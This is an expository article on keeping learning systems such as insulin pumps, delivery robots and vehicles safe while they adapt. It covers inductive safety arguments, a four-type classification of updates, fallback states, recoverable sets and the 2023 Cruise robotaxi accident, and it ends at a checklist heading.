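# Safe reconfiguration: keeping a learning system safe while it changes its behaviour

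## What safe reconfiguration is and why it might work

Safe reconfiguration is a strategy for keeping a learning system safe while its behaviour changes. A *learning system* here is one whose behaviour changes through data it gathers after its first approval or deployment. Nobody can check all of its later behaviour beforehand, because that behaviour does not exist yet. Engineers instead ensure that the system is always in a condition they have shown to be safe, in a protective state such as a controlled stop, or on a path between such conditions that has its own safety guarantee. The system may temporarily do less than it could, or nothing at all. Most of the ideas come from the engineering of aircraft and industrial controllers.

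The iLet Bionic Pancreas, an automatic insulin pump for people with type 1 diabetes, is an example of a learning system. Brusco (2023) reported that it starts with only the user's body weight and learns that person's insulin needs over time. Every five minutes it takes a reading from a glucose sensor and computes a dose of insulin, which can kill if it is too large. One of its three algorithms continually adapts to the wearer's background need for insulin, according to the device summary that Innolitics republishes. The US medical device regulator, the FDA (2023), cleared the dosing software in May 2023, including for children from the age of six. Reviewers could study the rule by which the software adapts, but not the doses it would produce in a particular child two years later.

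A system has to be demonstrably safe, and safety authorities normally want the evidence before it goes into service. *SaCS* (Hauge, 2014) describes a Norwegian project to build a railway interlocking, the equipment that keeps trains off conflicting routes. The rail administration gave up the project in 2009, after spending 420 million kroner on it, because the inspectorate had found substantial weaknesses in the requirements and the safety documentation.

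For aircraft, that demonstration rests on the assumption that engineers can specify, predict and verify correct behaviour before operation begins, as Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016) explain in *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Learning breaks this assumption in two ways. First, the parameters that a learning controller adjusts are real numbers, so even a narrow permitted range contains infinitely many possible settings, and tests cannot cover them all. Second, the controller's internal state depends on what it has learned so far, so two pumps of the same model will differ after two people have worn them for a year. Testers do not know that state, which makes it hard to say what the right output of a test would be.

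None of this applies to a controller that picks its settings from a table worked out in advance, or to a neural network that engineers train and then freeze before delivery. Both can be complicated, but each is a finished system that can be examined.

### The parts of the system and the terms

Diemert and Weber (2022), in *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, divide a self-adaptive system into two parts. The *managed system* does the work, such as steering the delivery robot or dosing the insulin. The *managing system* monitors the managed system and its surroundings, and changes the managed system's configuration. Only the managed system acts directly on the world, so hazards arise there, even when a bad choice by the managing system caused them.

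A *configuration* is everything that determines how the system behaves at a given time: parameters, components, permissions and operating limits. An *update* is any change to the configuration that results from learning. Even a small revision to the estimate of the pump wearer's background need is an update.

Diemert and Weber follow the safety researcher Nancy Leveson in defining a *hazard* as a system state, or set of conditions, that will lead to an accident when it coincides with particular worst-case conditions in the environment. A delivery robot that has rolled off the pavement into the road is in a hazardous state even if no car is coming. Engineers cannot control the car, so they work on preventing the hazard. A *safe configuration* is one that they have shown to keep the system out of hazardous states under stated operating conditions. The definition includes those conditions because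 a configuration that is safe on dry pavements may not be safe on ice.

A *fail-safe state* is a minimal-risk state that the system can enter and hold when its operators can no longer trust normal operation. For the robot, this might be standing still at the edge of the pavement. A *transition state* is a state that the system passes through while it changes configuration, and it needs its own safety guarantee. In an example from Wilkinson and colleagues, a learned parameter drifts out of its permitted range, and a monitor replaces it with a fixed value from the middle of the range. The fixed value is safe, but the sudden jump to it may not be, so the jump needs separate analysis. Diemert and Weber's definition of a safe adaptation likewise requires that neither the new configuration nor the steps taken to reach it lead to a hazard.

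The *fallback* is the simpler, verified controller or restricted mode that takes over from the learned one. Another automatic pump, the Omnipod 5, has a restricted mode for when valid glucose readings are missing. The user then gets no more than a preprogrammed background dose until a valid reading arrives, according to the summary on Innolitics. *Availability* is the share of time the system delivers its full function. A pump that spent one hour a day in such a mode would have an availability of 23/24, about 96 per cent, and might be no less safe.

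### The argument by induction

The case for safe reconfiguration has the form of a mathematical induction. Call the configuration at deployment C₀ and the configuration after n updates Cₙ. The argument has three premises:

1. C₀ is a safe configuration. Engineers verify it before deployment in the ordinary way.
2. The system may leave a safe configuration Cₙ only for another safe configuration Cₙ₊₁, and only through transition states that each have a guarantee.
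3. From Cₙ, from Cₙ₊₁ and from every state between them, the system can reach a fail-safe state before a hazard turns into an accident or a new hazard arises.

Suppose the system is in Cₙ and an update begins. If the update succeeds, the system is in Cₙ₊₁, which is safe, and the next update starts from there. If something goes wrong during the update, the system goes to a fail-safe state. Its return to work from that state is another transition and needs the same guarantee. Since the reasoning is the same for every n, minimum safety holds after any number of updates.

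In *Towards Patterns for Handling Safety Critical Adaptive Control Software*, the Norwegian safety researchers Hauge and Stølen state the same requirement in the language of software proofs. Their safety argument for an adaptive system includes a precondition for starting an adaptation, a postcondition that guarantees safety afterwards, and an explanation of why the transition always leads from the first to the second. Engineers who can show that this holds for every adaptation do not have to list the configurations the system will reach or predict what data it will receive.

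The conclusion depends on the inductive step, though, and in practice that step has some chance of error. Suppose that each of the pump's five-minute cycles counted as an update, and that the check on each update had a one-in-a-million chance of passing a dangerous one. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one dangerous update in a year's roughly 105,000 cycles would be about 10 per cent. Unlike a textbook induction, this one becomes less certain with each update, unless a single proof covers all the updates together or something else catches the errors.

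A system could satisfy every premise of the argument and still perform badly, for example by entering its fail-safe state on the first day and staying there. Diemert and Weber note that a parcel robot is safest if it never leaves the garage.

### Why reduced function might be enough

So the strategy is attractive only if people can accept a system that sometimes does less. In *Assured Reconfiguration* (2005), John Knight, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, argued that many safety-critical systems do not need to maintain complete function with ultra-high assurance, and that occasional operation with reduced but safe function is satisfactory.

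His reason was the cost of hiding faults completely. Designers have to duplicate the hardware, and every copy adds weight and needs power, space and shielding. The problem is harder for software, because extra copies do not remove design faults and Knight thought it infeasible to find them all. In his example from civil aviation, the permitted rate of catastrophic failure is 10⁻⁹ per hour, which he called "essentially impossible to demonstrate". If testing is the only evidence and failures occur at a constant rate, an engineer needs about three billion hours of operation without failure to support that figure with 95 per cent confidence, or some 340,000 years for one aircraft. Even without such proof, software built to the most demanding aviation level costs five times as much as non-critical software, according to an estimate cited by Hauge.

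Knight proposed keeping a system's rich function but not relying on it. He also rejected the alternative of building systems that do less, which he called naive because demand for function keeps growing. In his example of an unmanned aircraft, the autopilot can drop from full service to holding altitude only, and then to no service, while basic flight control continues. Strunk and Knight (2006), in *Dependability through Assured Reconfiguration in Embedded System Software*, conclude that the primary function can meet a lower standard than the system as a whole, because the system can switch to something simpler.

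Suppose, for illustration, that the primary function fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours and the changeover to the fallback fails once in 100,000 attempts. If the two failures are independent and the fallback works, both happen together at a rate of 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁹ per hour. Ordinary testing can check a failure rate of once in 10,000 hours for the primary function, so Knight expected much of the system to cost less to certify. But safety now depends on the changeover working almost every time, which is why Strunk and Knight centred their method on its formal properties.

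Knight was writing about faults, and his premise is harder to apply to learning. His design relies on *fail-stop* components, which stop when they fail instead of producing wrong output. A learned controller that has drifted into bad behaviour usually keeps running. Nothing has broken and no fault signal appears, so someone has to supply a test for bad behaviour, which a broken alternator does not need. Knight's premise also assumes that the fallback is used only occasionally. If a controller learns so erratically that the fallback is in charge half the time, few users will find the arrangement satisfactory, and there is little reason to use learning.

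### Three ways to secure the step

The induction does not show how to establish that the next configuration is safe, but there are at least three ways to do this for an adaptive controller.

The designers can limit how the controller adapts by fixing a range for each parameter and proving that every setting within the ranges is safe. One proof then covers all updates, so the yearly 10 per cent in the pump example does not build up. Wilkinson and colleagues require the parameters of their model flight controller to stay within ranges that guarantee stability and controllability. However, the best setting for a damaged aircraft or an unusual patient may lie outside the range, and the proof may be hard to get for something as complicated as a neural network that is still learning.

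Another approach is to let the controller propose any adaptation and check each one before committing it. This permits much larger changes, but the old configuration has to remain adequate while the checks run, and each check can be wrong.

The remaining approach is to limit the states in which the adaptive controller may act. A design that Hauge and Stølen call Trusted Backup runs an adaptive and a conventional controller side by side, with a monitor and a switch. The adaptive controller is in charge only while the monitor detects no anomaly and the plant is in a state where that controller can do no harm. Otherwise the switch hands control to the conventional one. The older Simplex architecture has much the same parts. Safety is claimed for the whole assembly rather than for the learned behaviour, so the proof has to cover the boundary of the permitted states, the monitor, the switch and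 the conventional controller.

Designers can combine the approaches. Wilkinson and colleagues collect techniques for a learning flight controller, including limits on what it may learn, real-time monitors with recovery logic, and a fader that smooths the change from conventional to adaptive control. Hauge and Stølen warn that designers who introduced adaptation to improve performance cannot argue that it improved safety, and can show at most that the risk remains acceptable.

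### Premises that can fail

Every guarantee in the induction covers only a list of hazards, and the list may be incomplete. Wilkinson and colleagues concede that no known stopping rule can reliably tell when a set of safety requirements is complete. The world also changes between updates. Diemert and Weber imagine a city that paints the edges of its pavements bright red, and the delivery robot can no longer find them. The robot has learned nothing new and still has the configuration that engineers approved, but it is no longer safe because the conditions in the approval no longer hold.

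A system may have no safe state to go to. An aircraft in the air cannot stop as a robot on the pavement can. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that when a controller rebuilds its own control law after severe damage, there may be no backup to revert to, because the conventional controller was designed for the undamaged aircraft. Safety then depends entirely on analysis done before deployment, which is the situation safe reconfiguration was supposed to avoid. Other fallbacks are safe only for a while. Innolitics records that when the iLet's sensor is unavailable, the device will continue dosing from hand-entered glucose readings, but only for a limited period.

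The simplest monitor raises an alarm when a learned value leaves its permitted range, but it can miss dangerous errors within that range. Wilkinson and colleagues describe flight controllers that calculate their control settings from learned estimates. In these controllers, an estimate can be wrong but still within its limits, which leaves the aircraft with less margin against disturbances than its designers intended.

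Finally, the learner may be able to affect the fallback, for example through a shared sensor, processor or memory. Wilkinson and colleagues mention neural networks that add neurons during operation and can grow until the computer no longer finishes its calculations in time. If the fallback runs on the same computer, it may miss its deadlines just when the system needs it. The multiplication that gave 10⁻⁹ is valid only if the learned function and the changeover fail independently. If one fault can disable both, the rate of dangerous failure may be close to that of the learned function alone, which in the example was once in 10,000 hours.

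## Deciding which changes the system may make by itself

The inductive argument treats all updates alike, but some can do far more harm than others. An insulin pump that learns when its wearer likes the screen dimmed could hardly hurt anyone, but one that learns how much insulin to give could kill. Designers have to decide in advance which kinds of update the system may make on its own and what evidence each kind needs. For this purpose, Diemert and Weber propose four types of update, based on how each can affect safety.

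Their scheme classifies kinds of update rather than single updates. A kind of update specifies which parameters may change and within what limits. One system may have several kinds. For example, the parcel robot could adapt its voice control to the local accent and its driving to the weather, and its designers would classify the two separately.

Changes can also be sorted by degree of autonomy, though this is a poor guide to danger. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey of robots that keep improving after delivery, orders them this way, from self-learning up to self-generation. A robot that invents a new greeting arguably shows more autonomy than one that retunes its knee joint, but the retuned knee could make the robot fall on someone.

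### What makes a change safe

Diemert and Weber call each configuration that a kind of update could install an *adaptation option*, and the sequence of steps that installs it an *adaptation action*. They consider that kind of update safe only if none of its options or actions could cause or contribute to a hazard.

A heater, for example, might overheat while changing between two safe settings if its software writes three new control values one after another, because the controller then runs briefly on a mixture of old and new values that nobody has examined. *Towards Model Co-evolution Across Self-Adaptation Steps for Combined Safety and Security Analysis* (Witte, Groner and colleagues, 2022) says that security analysis methods also leave out the intermediate steps of an adaptation, during which a system may be briefly open to attack.

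### One water heater in four versions

Diemert and Weber illustrate the types with an imaginary water heater. Water flows in at a varying temperature and rate, an element heats it, and it flows out at the same rate. The controller sets the heating power from the gap between the actual and target temperatures, the accumulated gap, and how fast the gap is changing. Three numbers, the *gains*, determine how strongly it reacts to each. The hazard is that water flows out at more than 90 °C for more than 2 seconds.

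The managing system may change the gains so that the water reaches a newly raised target in less than 60 seconds. Larger gains get it there faster but make it more likely to overshoot.

**Type 0: no effect on safety functions.** In this version, a separate cut-off device measures the outflow temperature. If it passes 90 °C, the device closes a valve and switches off the heating within 2 seconds. The managing system can then set the gains to any value. The designers still need a *safety case*, a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Here it must show that the cut-off reliably detects and stops overheating, and that no update to the gains can impair it. Neither claim depends on what the gains are, so updating them never requires a change to the safety case.

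This design gives the controller a lot of freedom and needs only a valve and a thermometer, and Diemert and Weber say they would probably choose it for a real heater. It makes the heater less available, because the hot water stops each time the controller learns something bad. It also works only for a hazard that a simple, separate device can detect and end. For the parcel robot, such a device would have to recognise the edge of the pavement, which is the same task that the robot needs to adapt to.

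**Type I: all options shown safe beforehand.** Here the heater has no cut-off, and the managing system chooses among ten settings of the gains. Engineers have shown by analysis and simulation that none of the ten can cause the hazard anywhere in the *operating domain*, the conditions under which the system is approved to work. In the safety case, they must argue that the heater will use only these ten settings, that each is safe throughout the domain, and that switching between them is safe. This safety case also stays fixed after delivery.

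The managing system can still use machine learning to pick the best setting for a household. If it picks badly, the water heats slowly, but nobody is scalded. Diemert and Weber therefore consider what the learning can change, rather than whether the system uses learning. The allowed settings can also include a continuous range of gains if one proof covers the whole range, as with the parameter ranges that Wilkinson and colleagues set for their flight controller.

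Unlike the cut-off design, this one needs no separate protective device and doesn't shut the heater down whenever the controller has learned badly. But every setting has to be safe under the worst combination of inflow temperature and rate, so all the settings will be conservative. The work also grows quickly with the size of the system, since twenty components with ten settings each have 10²⁰ combinations. Trapp and Schneider (2014) warn of this kind of growth in *Safety Assurance of Open Adaptive Systems*. Adding an eleventh setting later may also be expensive. They report that in aviation, recertifying a system after a small change can cost about as much as the original certification, or more.

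**Type II** covers options that are safe only under added operating limits. This heater also has ten settings, but each is safe only for certain inflow conditions. It starts with setting 1, which is cautious and suits a wide range of conditions. Setting 9 has large gains, and engineers have approved it only for fast inflow below 2 °C, as in a northern town. Before using setting 9, the managing system measures the inflow for an extended period and confirms statistically that it is consistently that cold and fast. The system then changes the gains, writes the new limits into the safety case and adds the measurements as evidence.

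Part of the safety case therefore changes while the heater is in use. Besides the claims about the list and the switching, the safety case has to show that the current conditions satisfy the limits. It also has to show either that the heater will safely handle any breach or that a breach is sufficiently unlikely.

In return, the heater performs better in the conditions it meets. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a similar gain mathematically. The method divides the possible operating parameters into bins and works out, for each bin k, the set Aₖ of states from which the system is certain to recover. If only bins 3 and 4 can occur at present, the system is safe in any state in both A₃ and A₄. A guarantee for ten bins would need states common to all ten sets, and that region can only be smaller or the same.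 The larger region is valid only while the system stays within the two bins, and the method assumes that information about which bins can occur is available.

In the Fraunhofer article *Adaptive Safety Control* (2023), Mario Trapp describes a driverless people mover with two safety concepts, each acceptable only in its own situation. When travelling above 5 km/h, the vehicle stops as soon as pedestrians come too close. That rule would leave it stuck permanently in a crowd, so from a standstill it edges into gaps while checking whether people are paying attention and moving aside.

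**Type III: options that can be judged only at run time.** The last heater has a neural network as its controller, and the managing system can change the network's weights and number of layers. Nobody can list all the possible networks and approve them in advance, so the managing system runs each candidate through a set of simulated scenarios and installs it if it passes. It stores the results in the safety case and restarts its count of near-limit time.

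That count is a *safety performance indicator*, a measurement that should warn of a hazard before it occurs. It adds up the time the outflow spends within 5 per cent of the limit (above 85.5 °C). If the total passes a threshold, such as 60 seconds in the last hour, the heater takes a fail-safe action and resets the controller's configuration.

Engineers must establish more in the safety case here, and with weaker evidence. Before delivery, they must argue that the procedure for judging candidates is suitable, that the heater will not install a network that fails it, that installation is safe, and that the heater responds to its indicators. They must also argue that the whole arrangement is "reasonably" safe on the evidence then available. During operation, the test results and the indicator must continue to support the case. Diemert and Weber accept that some uncertainty will remain, because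 an automatic assessment can be wrong.

A system that generates its own configurations can behave in ways that nobody thought of in advance. *Lifelong Robot Recomposition via Persistent Categorical Modeling for Unified Task-Driven Co-Design* (2026) describes a robot system that generates new combinations of hardware, software and behaviour, whereas earlier frameworks choose from variants listed at design time. The designer is less certain how such a system will behave, and its changes sometimes take longer. A heater can keep its old network while the simulations run, but some controllers have less time. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) gives the example of a mobile-network controller that works on timescales between 10 milliseconds and 1 second. Any check inside that loop has to finish in time, so a more thorough check may be impossible.

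The heater's indicator also has a gap, because it can catch a controller that approaches the limit gradually but not one that suddenly exceeds it. Suppose a new network lets the outflow jump from 80 °C to 95 °C within a few seconds. The hazard occurs after 2 seconds above 90 °C, when the indicator has counted only a small part of its 60-second allowance. Choosing better indicators is not straightforward. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) criticises the founding research on evolving safety cases for never explaining concretely how to define the monitors or how to respond when one reports a violation.

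### How the sorting goes wrong

The Type 0 classification takes the least work, so designers have a reason to claim it too readily. A separate cut-off is independent of the learning controller only if the two don't share parts such as sensors or power supplies. If they share a thermometer that reads 10 °C too low, water at 95 °C registers as 85 °C, so the controller keeps heating and the cut-off doesn't trip. A shared power supply could be just as bad. If the controller learns to heat at full power, the voltage may drop and restart the cut-off's processor while the heating element stays on.

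Even monitoring a system can disturb it. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) describes a measuring component that sends a controller so many requests that the controller's critical tasks run short of processor time.

Making the cut-off independent is thus a design choice that adds cost. The heater might need a second thermometer, a separate power supply, and a valve that a spring closes when the power fails. The managing system should also be unable to change the cut-off's software or its 90 °C limit. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026) lists a similar criterion for industrial readiness, that changes made through learning must not be able to bypass the standalone safety logic.

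An update that leaves the safety function alone can still be unsafe if it changes that function's inputs. Suppose the cut-off needs half a second to confirm an excessive temperature and one second to close the valve, which leaves half a second to spare before the heater becomes hazardous. The managing system then learns to smooth the noisy signal from a shared thermometer, which delays each reading by a second. The valve now closes after 2.5 seconds, half a second too late, although the cut-off itself hasn't changed. The robot's accent training, which Diemert and Weber think unlikely to affect safety, would also need reassessing if bystanders could stop the robot by shouting at it.

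Such effects can spread through a system. In another of Trapp's examples, a car enters a cold valley and the sensor that measures how fast it is turning loses its calibration. The car replaces the sensor's reading with a lower-quality estimate, and the components that use this value then have to adapt. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning robots, therefore recommends testing an updated controller together with its monitor, safety filter and fallback. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) calls an update process safe only if it also checks that the assumptions behind the runtime guard still hold after the change.

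The danger with the cold-water setting is that an operating limit stops holding. Inflow temperature usually changes over weeks, but the flow can drop in a second when somebody half closes a tap. At constant heating power, halving the flow doubles the temperature rise, so water that was being heated from 2 °C to 50 °C would head for 98 °C unless the controller cut the power in time. Nobody has shown that it would, because engineers approved setting 9 only for fast flow. Weeks of measurements provide little evidence about that second, and if a reading were late or missing, the managing system would be relying on conditions that no longer held.

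Kreutz, Weiß and Trapp (2025) address part of this problem in *Modeling Safe Adaptation Spaces for Self-Adaptive Systems Using Contextual Safety Concept Trees*. Their method lets engineers assess safety at design time and lets the system determine during operation which configurations are safe in its current context. It combines imprecise observations from several sources, and they tried it in a case study with mobile robots. However, knowing the context better does not give the heater more time to react to the tap.

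### Use and criticism of the scheme

In their 2022 paper, Diemert and Weber called their single example, a heater, "clearly insufficient" as validation and said they might have missed some types. They originally required every Type II update to tighten the operating limits, so a heater that had moved to setting 9 in winter could not have gone back to setting 1 in spring. Their 2023 paper changed this rule to allow a return to an earlier configuration if that configuration's conditions hold.

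That paper also uses the scheme in hazard analysis. Analysts ask how each control action could contribute to a hazard if the system performs it wrongly, at the wrong time or not at all. The type of update determines which extra failures they look for, such as a corrupted list of approved settings in Type I. Diemert and Weber found 8 unsafe control actions for the Type II heater, 29 for a Type III wireless sensor network and 45 for a Type III unmanned underwater vehicle. The Type III systems are also more complicated, so the higher counts may not be due to their type. Diemert and Weber did not compare their method with the ordinary form of the analysis, or test whether other analysts would reach the same results. Independent evaluations of the four types seem to be lacking.

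Some of the strongest objections to the simpler types predate the scheme. Trapp and Schneider judged in 2014 that separate devices for catching failures at run time still had very limited effect in practice. Trapp's later article compares fixed safeguards to the light barriers around factory machines. A rule for a car's following distance must assume how hard vehicles can brake, and the right value for a dry road is wrong on snow. A safeguard that always assumes the worst case makes the car leave needlessly large gaps. But if the safeguard adapts to the weather, its changes affect a safety function, and designers can no longer treat them as Type 0.

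The sensor network reports incidents to security staff, and in one of Diemert and Weber's scenarios interference cuts off some of its sensors. The managing system has conflicting goals, finds no configuration that satisfies them all, and leaves everything as it is. An incident then occurs and nobody hears of it. The system made no unsafe change, but it stayed in a configuration that was no longer safe. Refusing an update therefore protects people only if the current configuration is safe or the system can switch to one that is.

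## Choosing the safe configuration and the fail-safe state

Before deployment, engineers choose the safe configuration or fail-safe state that the system will fall back on. They do this in four steps:

1. They list the hazards for each situation in which the system works.
2. For each hazard, they find the least function that avoids it.
3. They decide whether the system can stop or has to keep operating for a while.
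4. They show that it can reach the chosen state from wherever trouble may start, and that it can stay there.

The main hazards for the parcel robot on a pavement are rolling into the road and running into somebody. Brakes can prevent both, so standing still is its fail-safe state. But standing still is hazardous halfway across a road. To reach the kerb, the robot needs brakes, steering and enough perception to avoid people. One system may therefore need several fail-safe states and a reliable way to tell which situation it is in.

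The second step keeps the fallback's functions to a minimum because engineers have to verify everything it uses, and all of it has to work just after something else has failed. If the robot needs its camera to reach the kerb, a broken camera leaves it stranded in the road. The fourth step is needed because some states are safe only briefly. A robot parked on a slope needs a brake that stays on when the battery runs out, and someone has to collect the robot.

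### Systems that can stop and systems that cannot

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), an assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, compares two machines that can no longer recognise their surroundings. A robot vacuum cleaner can switch off, but a moving driverless car may have to slow down gradually and send warning signals. Cutting all its power at speed could leave it rolling without steering, perhaps into oncoming traffic. The car's fail-safe state is a standstill in a suitable place, so it has to keep driving until it reaches one.

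A *fail-safe* design responds to a failure by giving up its normal function and entering its fail-safe state. A *fail-operational* design keeps enough function after a failure to continue safely, at least for a time. An aircraft has to be fail-operational until it lands. A car on a motorway has to be fail-operational only for the seconds it takes to reach the hard shoulder. Even so, its brakes, steering, power supply and some of its sensors must keep working after any single failure, which is expensive and requires some of the duplicated hardware that Knight wanted to avoid.

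Poretschkin and colleagues similarly distinguish fail-safe states from *fault tolerance*. If a failure is isolated or short and its risk is manageable, they want the system to maintain its basic functions until the fault is over. For instance, when environment recognition fails, the software can briefly rely on its most recent description of the surroundings. If the failure would spread, or if the system would lose all function and the risk would be uncontrollable, the system has to enter a fail-safe state. In extreme cases this can mean deliberately destroying the machine.

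For each fail-safe strategy, they require developers to specify five things: the errors that trigger it, the longest acceptable delay before it starts, the state it should reach, how reliably it reaches that state, and the most damage that can be justified along the way. The damage limit is necessary because a car that brakes hard as a fail-safe may be hit from behind. If a strategy could itself cause damage, developers must show that they considered alternatives and chose the least damaging one. Developers must also test the strategy by deliberately setting off the detectors that trigger it.

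### The recoverable set

A fallback has to take over early enough to work. The *recoverable set* contains the states from which the fallback can still keep the system safe.

Consider a vehicle whose fallback is to brake to a standstill before a fixed obstacle. Its state consists of its speed v and its distance d from the obstacle. If the fallback takes t seconds to react and then slows the vehicle at a constant rate a, the vehicle travels vt before the brakes act and v²/(2a) while they do. The recoverable set contains every state in which

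d ≥ vt + v²/(2a).

At 10 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking at 5 m/s², the vehicle needs 5 + 10 = 15 m to stop. If worn brakes or a wet road reduce the braking to 4 m/s², it needs 5 + 12.5 = 17.5 m, so the fallback has a smaller recoverable set even though its software is unchanged. A vehicle 16 m from an obstacle could have stopped in time with the original braking, but would now hit it at about 3.5 m/s.

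The monitor must switch to the fallback before the vehicle leaves the recoverable set, so a smaller set also restricts what the learned controller can do. For example, if the controller normally drives at 10 m/s with 15 m of clear road, it must slow to about 9.1 m/s with the same clear distance once the brakes have weakened.

The same calculation shows how long a vehicle can keep driving with an unreliable sensor. In an example from Poretschkin and colleagues, a car may temporarily override detections that are too uncertain to give an object's position if the last known distance was large enough for the car's speed. Otherwise it should brake immediately. Suppose the vehicle with good brakes last measured a stationary obstacle 35 m ahead. It needs 15 m to stop, which leaves 20 m, or two seconds at 10 m/s. If the obstacle could be moving towards it, the vehicle has less time.

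### Reducing function by degrees

A vehicle with weakened brakes may not have to stop altogether. *Adaptive Operational Design Domain* (Mut, Sauter and colleagues, 2024), a presentation from the German Aerospace Center, describes a fallback that shrinks the operating domain instead. In its example, an undamaged vehicle can brake with a force of up to 3 kilonewtons (kN), and its operating domain includes only situations that need up to 2 kN. If damage reduces the maximum to 2.3 kN, the brakes still cover the whole domain and the vehicle can carry on as before. If the maximum falls to 1.5 kN, the vehicle restricts itself to situations that need no more than 0.98 kN, which keeps about a third of its braking force in reserve, as before the damage.

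The vehicle lowers its top speed to stay within the smaller domain. Mut and colleagues reduce the speed in proportion to the lost braking force to keep the maximum braking distance constant, so a vehicle with half its braking force would travel at half its speed. But by their own formula for braking distance, v²/(2a), a vehicle with half the deceleration can brake within the same distance from about 71 per cent of its former speed. The proportional rule is therefore stricter than necessary and errs on the side of safety.

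They also tried the idea in a traffic simulator, cutting the top speed to 5 m/s in one run and 2 m/s in another. The vehicle avoided collisions in both runs but reached its goal in only one. Two runs are weak evidence of safety. A car limited to 2 m/s would also be a hazard on a motorway, so its reduced domain would have to exclude such roads.

Designers can arrange several fallbacks in order, as Knight did for his autopilot. A delivery vehicle might first slow down, then drive to the kerb, and finally stop where it is. With more levels, the vehicle stays useful for longer and loses less time to full stops. But each level has its own hazards and recoverable set, and engineers must also verify the transitions between levels.

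### Finding the set for harder systems

The braking example has a simple formula because the vehicle moves along a straight line. A robot following a curved path can be too far to one side and also point in the wrong direction, and each error affects the other. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* reviews methods for such cases. A controller's *region of attraction* is the set of starting states from which it is certain to stabilise the system. If the estimate of the fallback's region is too large, the learned controller may stay in charge until the fallback can no longer help, and if it is too small, the fallback takes over unnecessarily.

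One method uses a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity V that behaves like the energy of a ball settling at the bottom of a bowl. V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If V falls as the system moves through the region where V ≤ c (except at the target), a system that starts in that region cannot leave, because V would have to rise.

For example, suppose that a fallback steers a robot so that its sideways distance e from the path, in metres, changes at the rate

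de/dt = −e + e³.

The function V = e² changes at the rate 2e × (−e + e³) = −2e²(1 − e²), which is negative whenever the robot is off the path by less than 1 m. A robot that starts within that distance returns to the path, and one that starts further out drifts away. If the pavement ends 0.8 m from the path, the recoverable set is smaller, because a robot that starts 0.9 m out would come back but is already in the road.

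For a linear system, engineers can find V by solving a matrix equation. Nonlinear systems are harder, and the regions engineers can prove for them are often ellipsoids that cover only part of the true set. A single function that must cover every load and road surface gives an even smaller region. The proof also assumes that the equations describe the real machine. If the tyres grip less than the equations imply, V may rise where engineers proved it would fall.

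*Reachability analysis* checks whole sets of states. The engineer starts with a small box of possible positions and headings and computes every state the robot could reach from it under the fallback. If none of these states is hazardous and the robot always ends in a region already known to be safe, every state in the box is recoverable. By repeating this for neighbouring boxes, the engineer can map recoverable regions too irregular for an ellipsoid to capture.

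This method also requires a correct model and bounds on anything uncertain, such as the wind or the robot's load. At each step, the software encloses a curved set in a simpler shape that is slightly too large, and the excess accumulates. If the bounds are right, this error is safe, because it only makes the engineer reject some boxes that were recoverable. Precise calculations take a lot of computing and are usually too slow to run during operation, so engineers do them in advance.

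*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* first establishes a core region by *contraction analysis*, a relative of Lyapunov's method that checks whether neighbouring trajectories converge. It then uses reachability analysis to add the states from which the robot is certain to enter the core. The paper tests the resulting controller in simulation and on a real robot, and reports that it stayed safe under injected faults.

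### The Cruise robotaxi accident

All these calculations depend on accurate information about the system's own state and the location of obstacles. An accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows what can happen when the system lacks it. The main account is a law firm's investigation, which Cruise (2024), the robotaxi subsidiary of General Motors, commissioned and filed with the California utilities regulator. It includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

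A human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody on board. The car braked just before the impact, hit her at about 30 km/h, ran over her and came to a stop. Less than a tenth of a second later, it started to pull over with her underneath. It dragged her about 6 metres, at up to 12 km/h, before its final stop.

Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. It traced the second movement to the software misclassifying the collision. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors had a clear view only of the pedestrian's raised leg, and the software placed her at the side of the car instead of in front. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop. The software classified the impact as a side collision, for which the response was to pull over and stop in the outermost lane.

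The car was already in that lane and did not need to move. But its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software did not accept the position as a place to stop. A camera on the left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify them as part of a person. The car finally stopped because one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which put the system into a degraded mode. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving any further.

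The car was trying to reach what the industry calls a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, calls this "at best, a relative statement". The industry defines it only as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, so the remaining risk need not be minimal. Pulling over is often sensible, because a car that stops in traffic can block an ambulance or cause another collision. Cruise had already drawn heavy criticism for stranded cars that blocked streets, and Koopman suspects that this influenced the design. But pulling over is safe only if nobody is under the car, so the safety of a fail-safe action depends on whether the system has assessed the situation correctly.

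Koopman argues that after a collision a car should not move until it has located every vulnerable road user nearby, including anyone who might be underneath. He also thinks a brief wait for remote assistance would be justified. Cruise's remote operators connected within about five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already dragging the pedestrian.

Just after a collision, keeping the brakes on is a better default than driving to the kerb, because it requires almost no knowledge of the surroundings. Driving to the kerb requires a great deal of that knowledge when it is least reliable. Staying put is not always right, though, since the car might have stopped on a level crossing.

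Exponent relied on data that Cruise supplied, and Koopman advises readers to assume that both parts of the investigation present the company as favourably as possible. But the findings of a wrong classification and a second movement are unfavourable to Cruise, so there is little reason to doubt them.

### A checklist for the minimum-risk strategy

Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, from the University of York, tell developers to plan for the times when a system leaves its operating domain while still running autonomously. The plan for how it should then respond is its *minimum-risk strategy*. As a checklist, their guidance requires developers to do the following:

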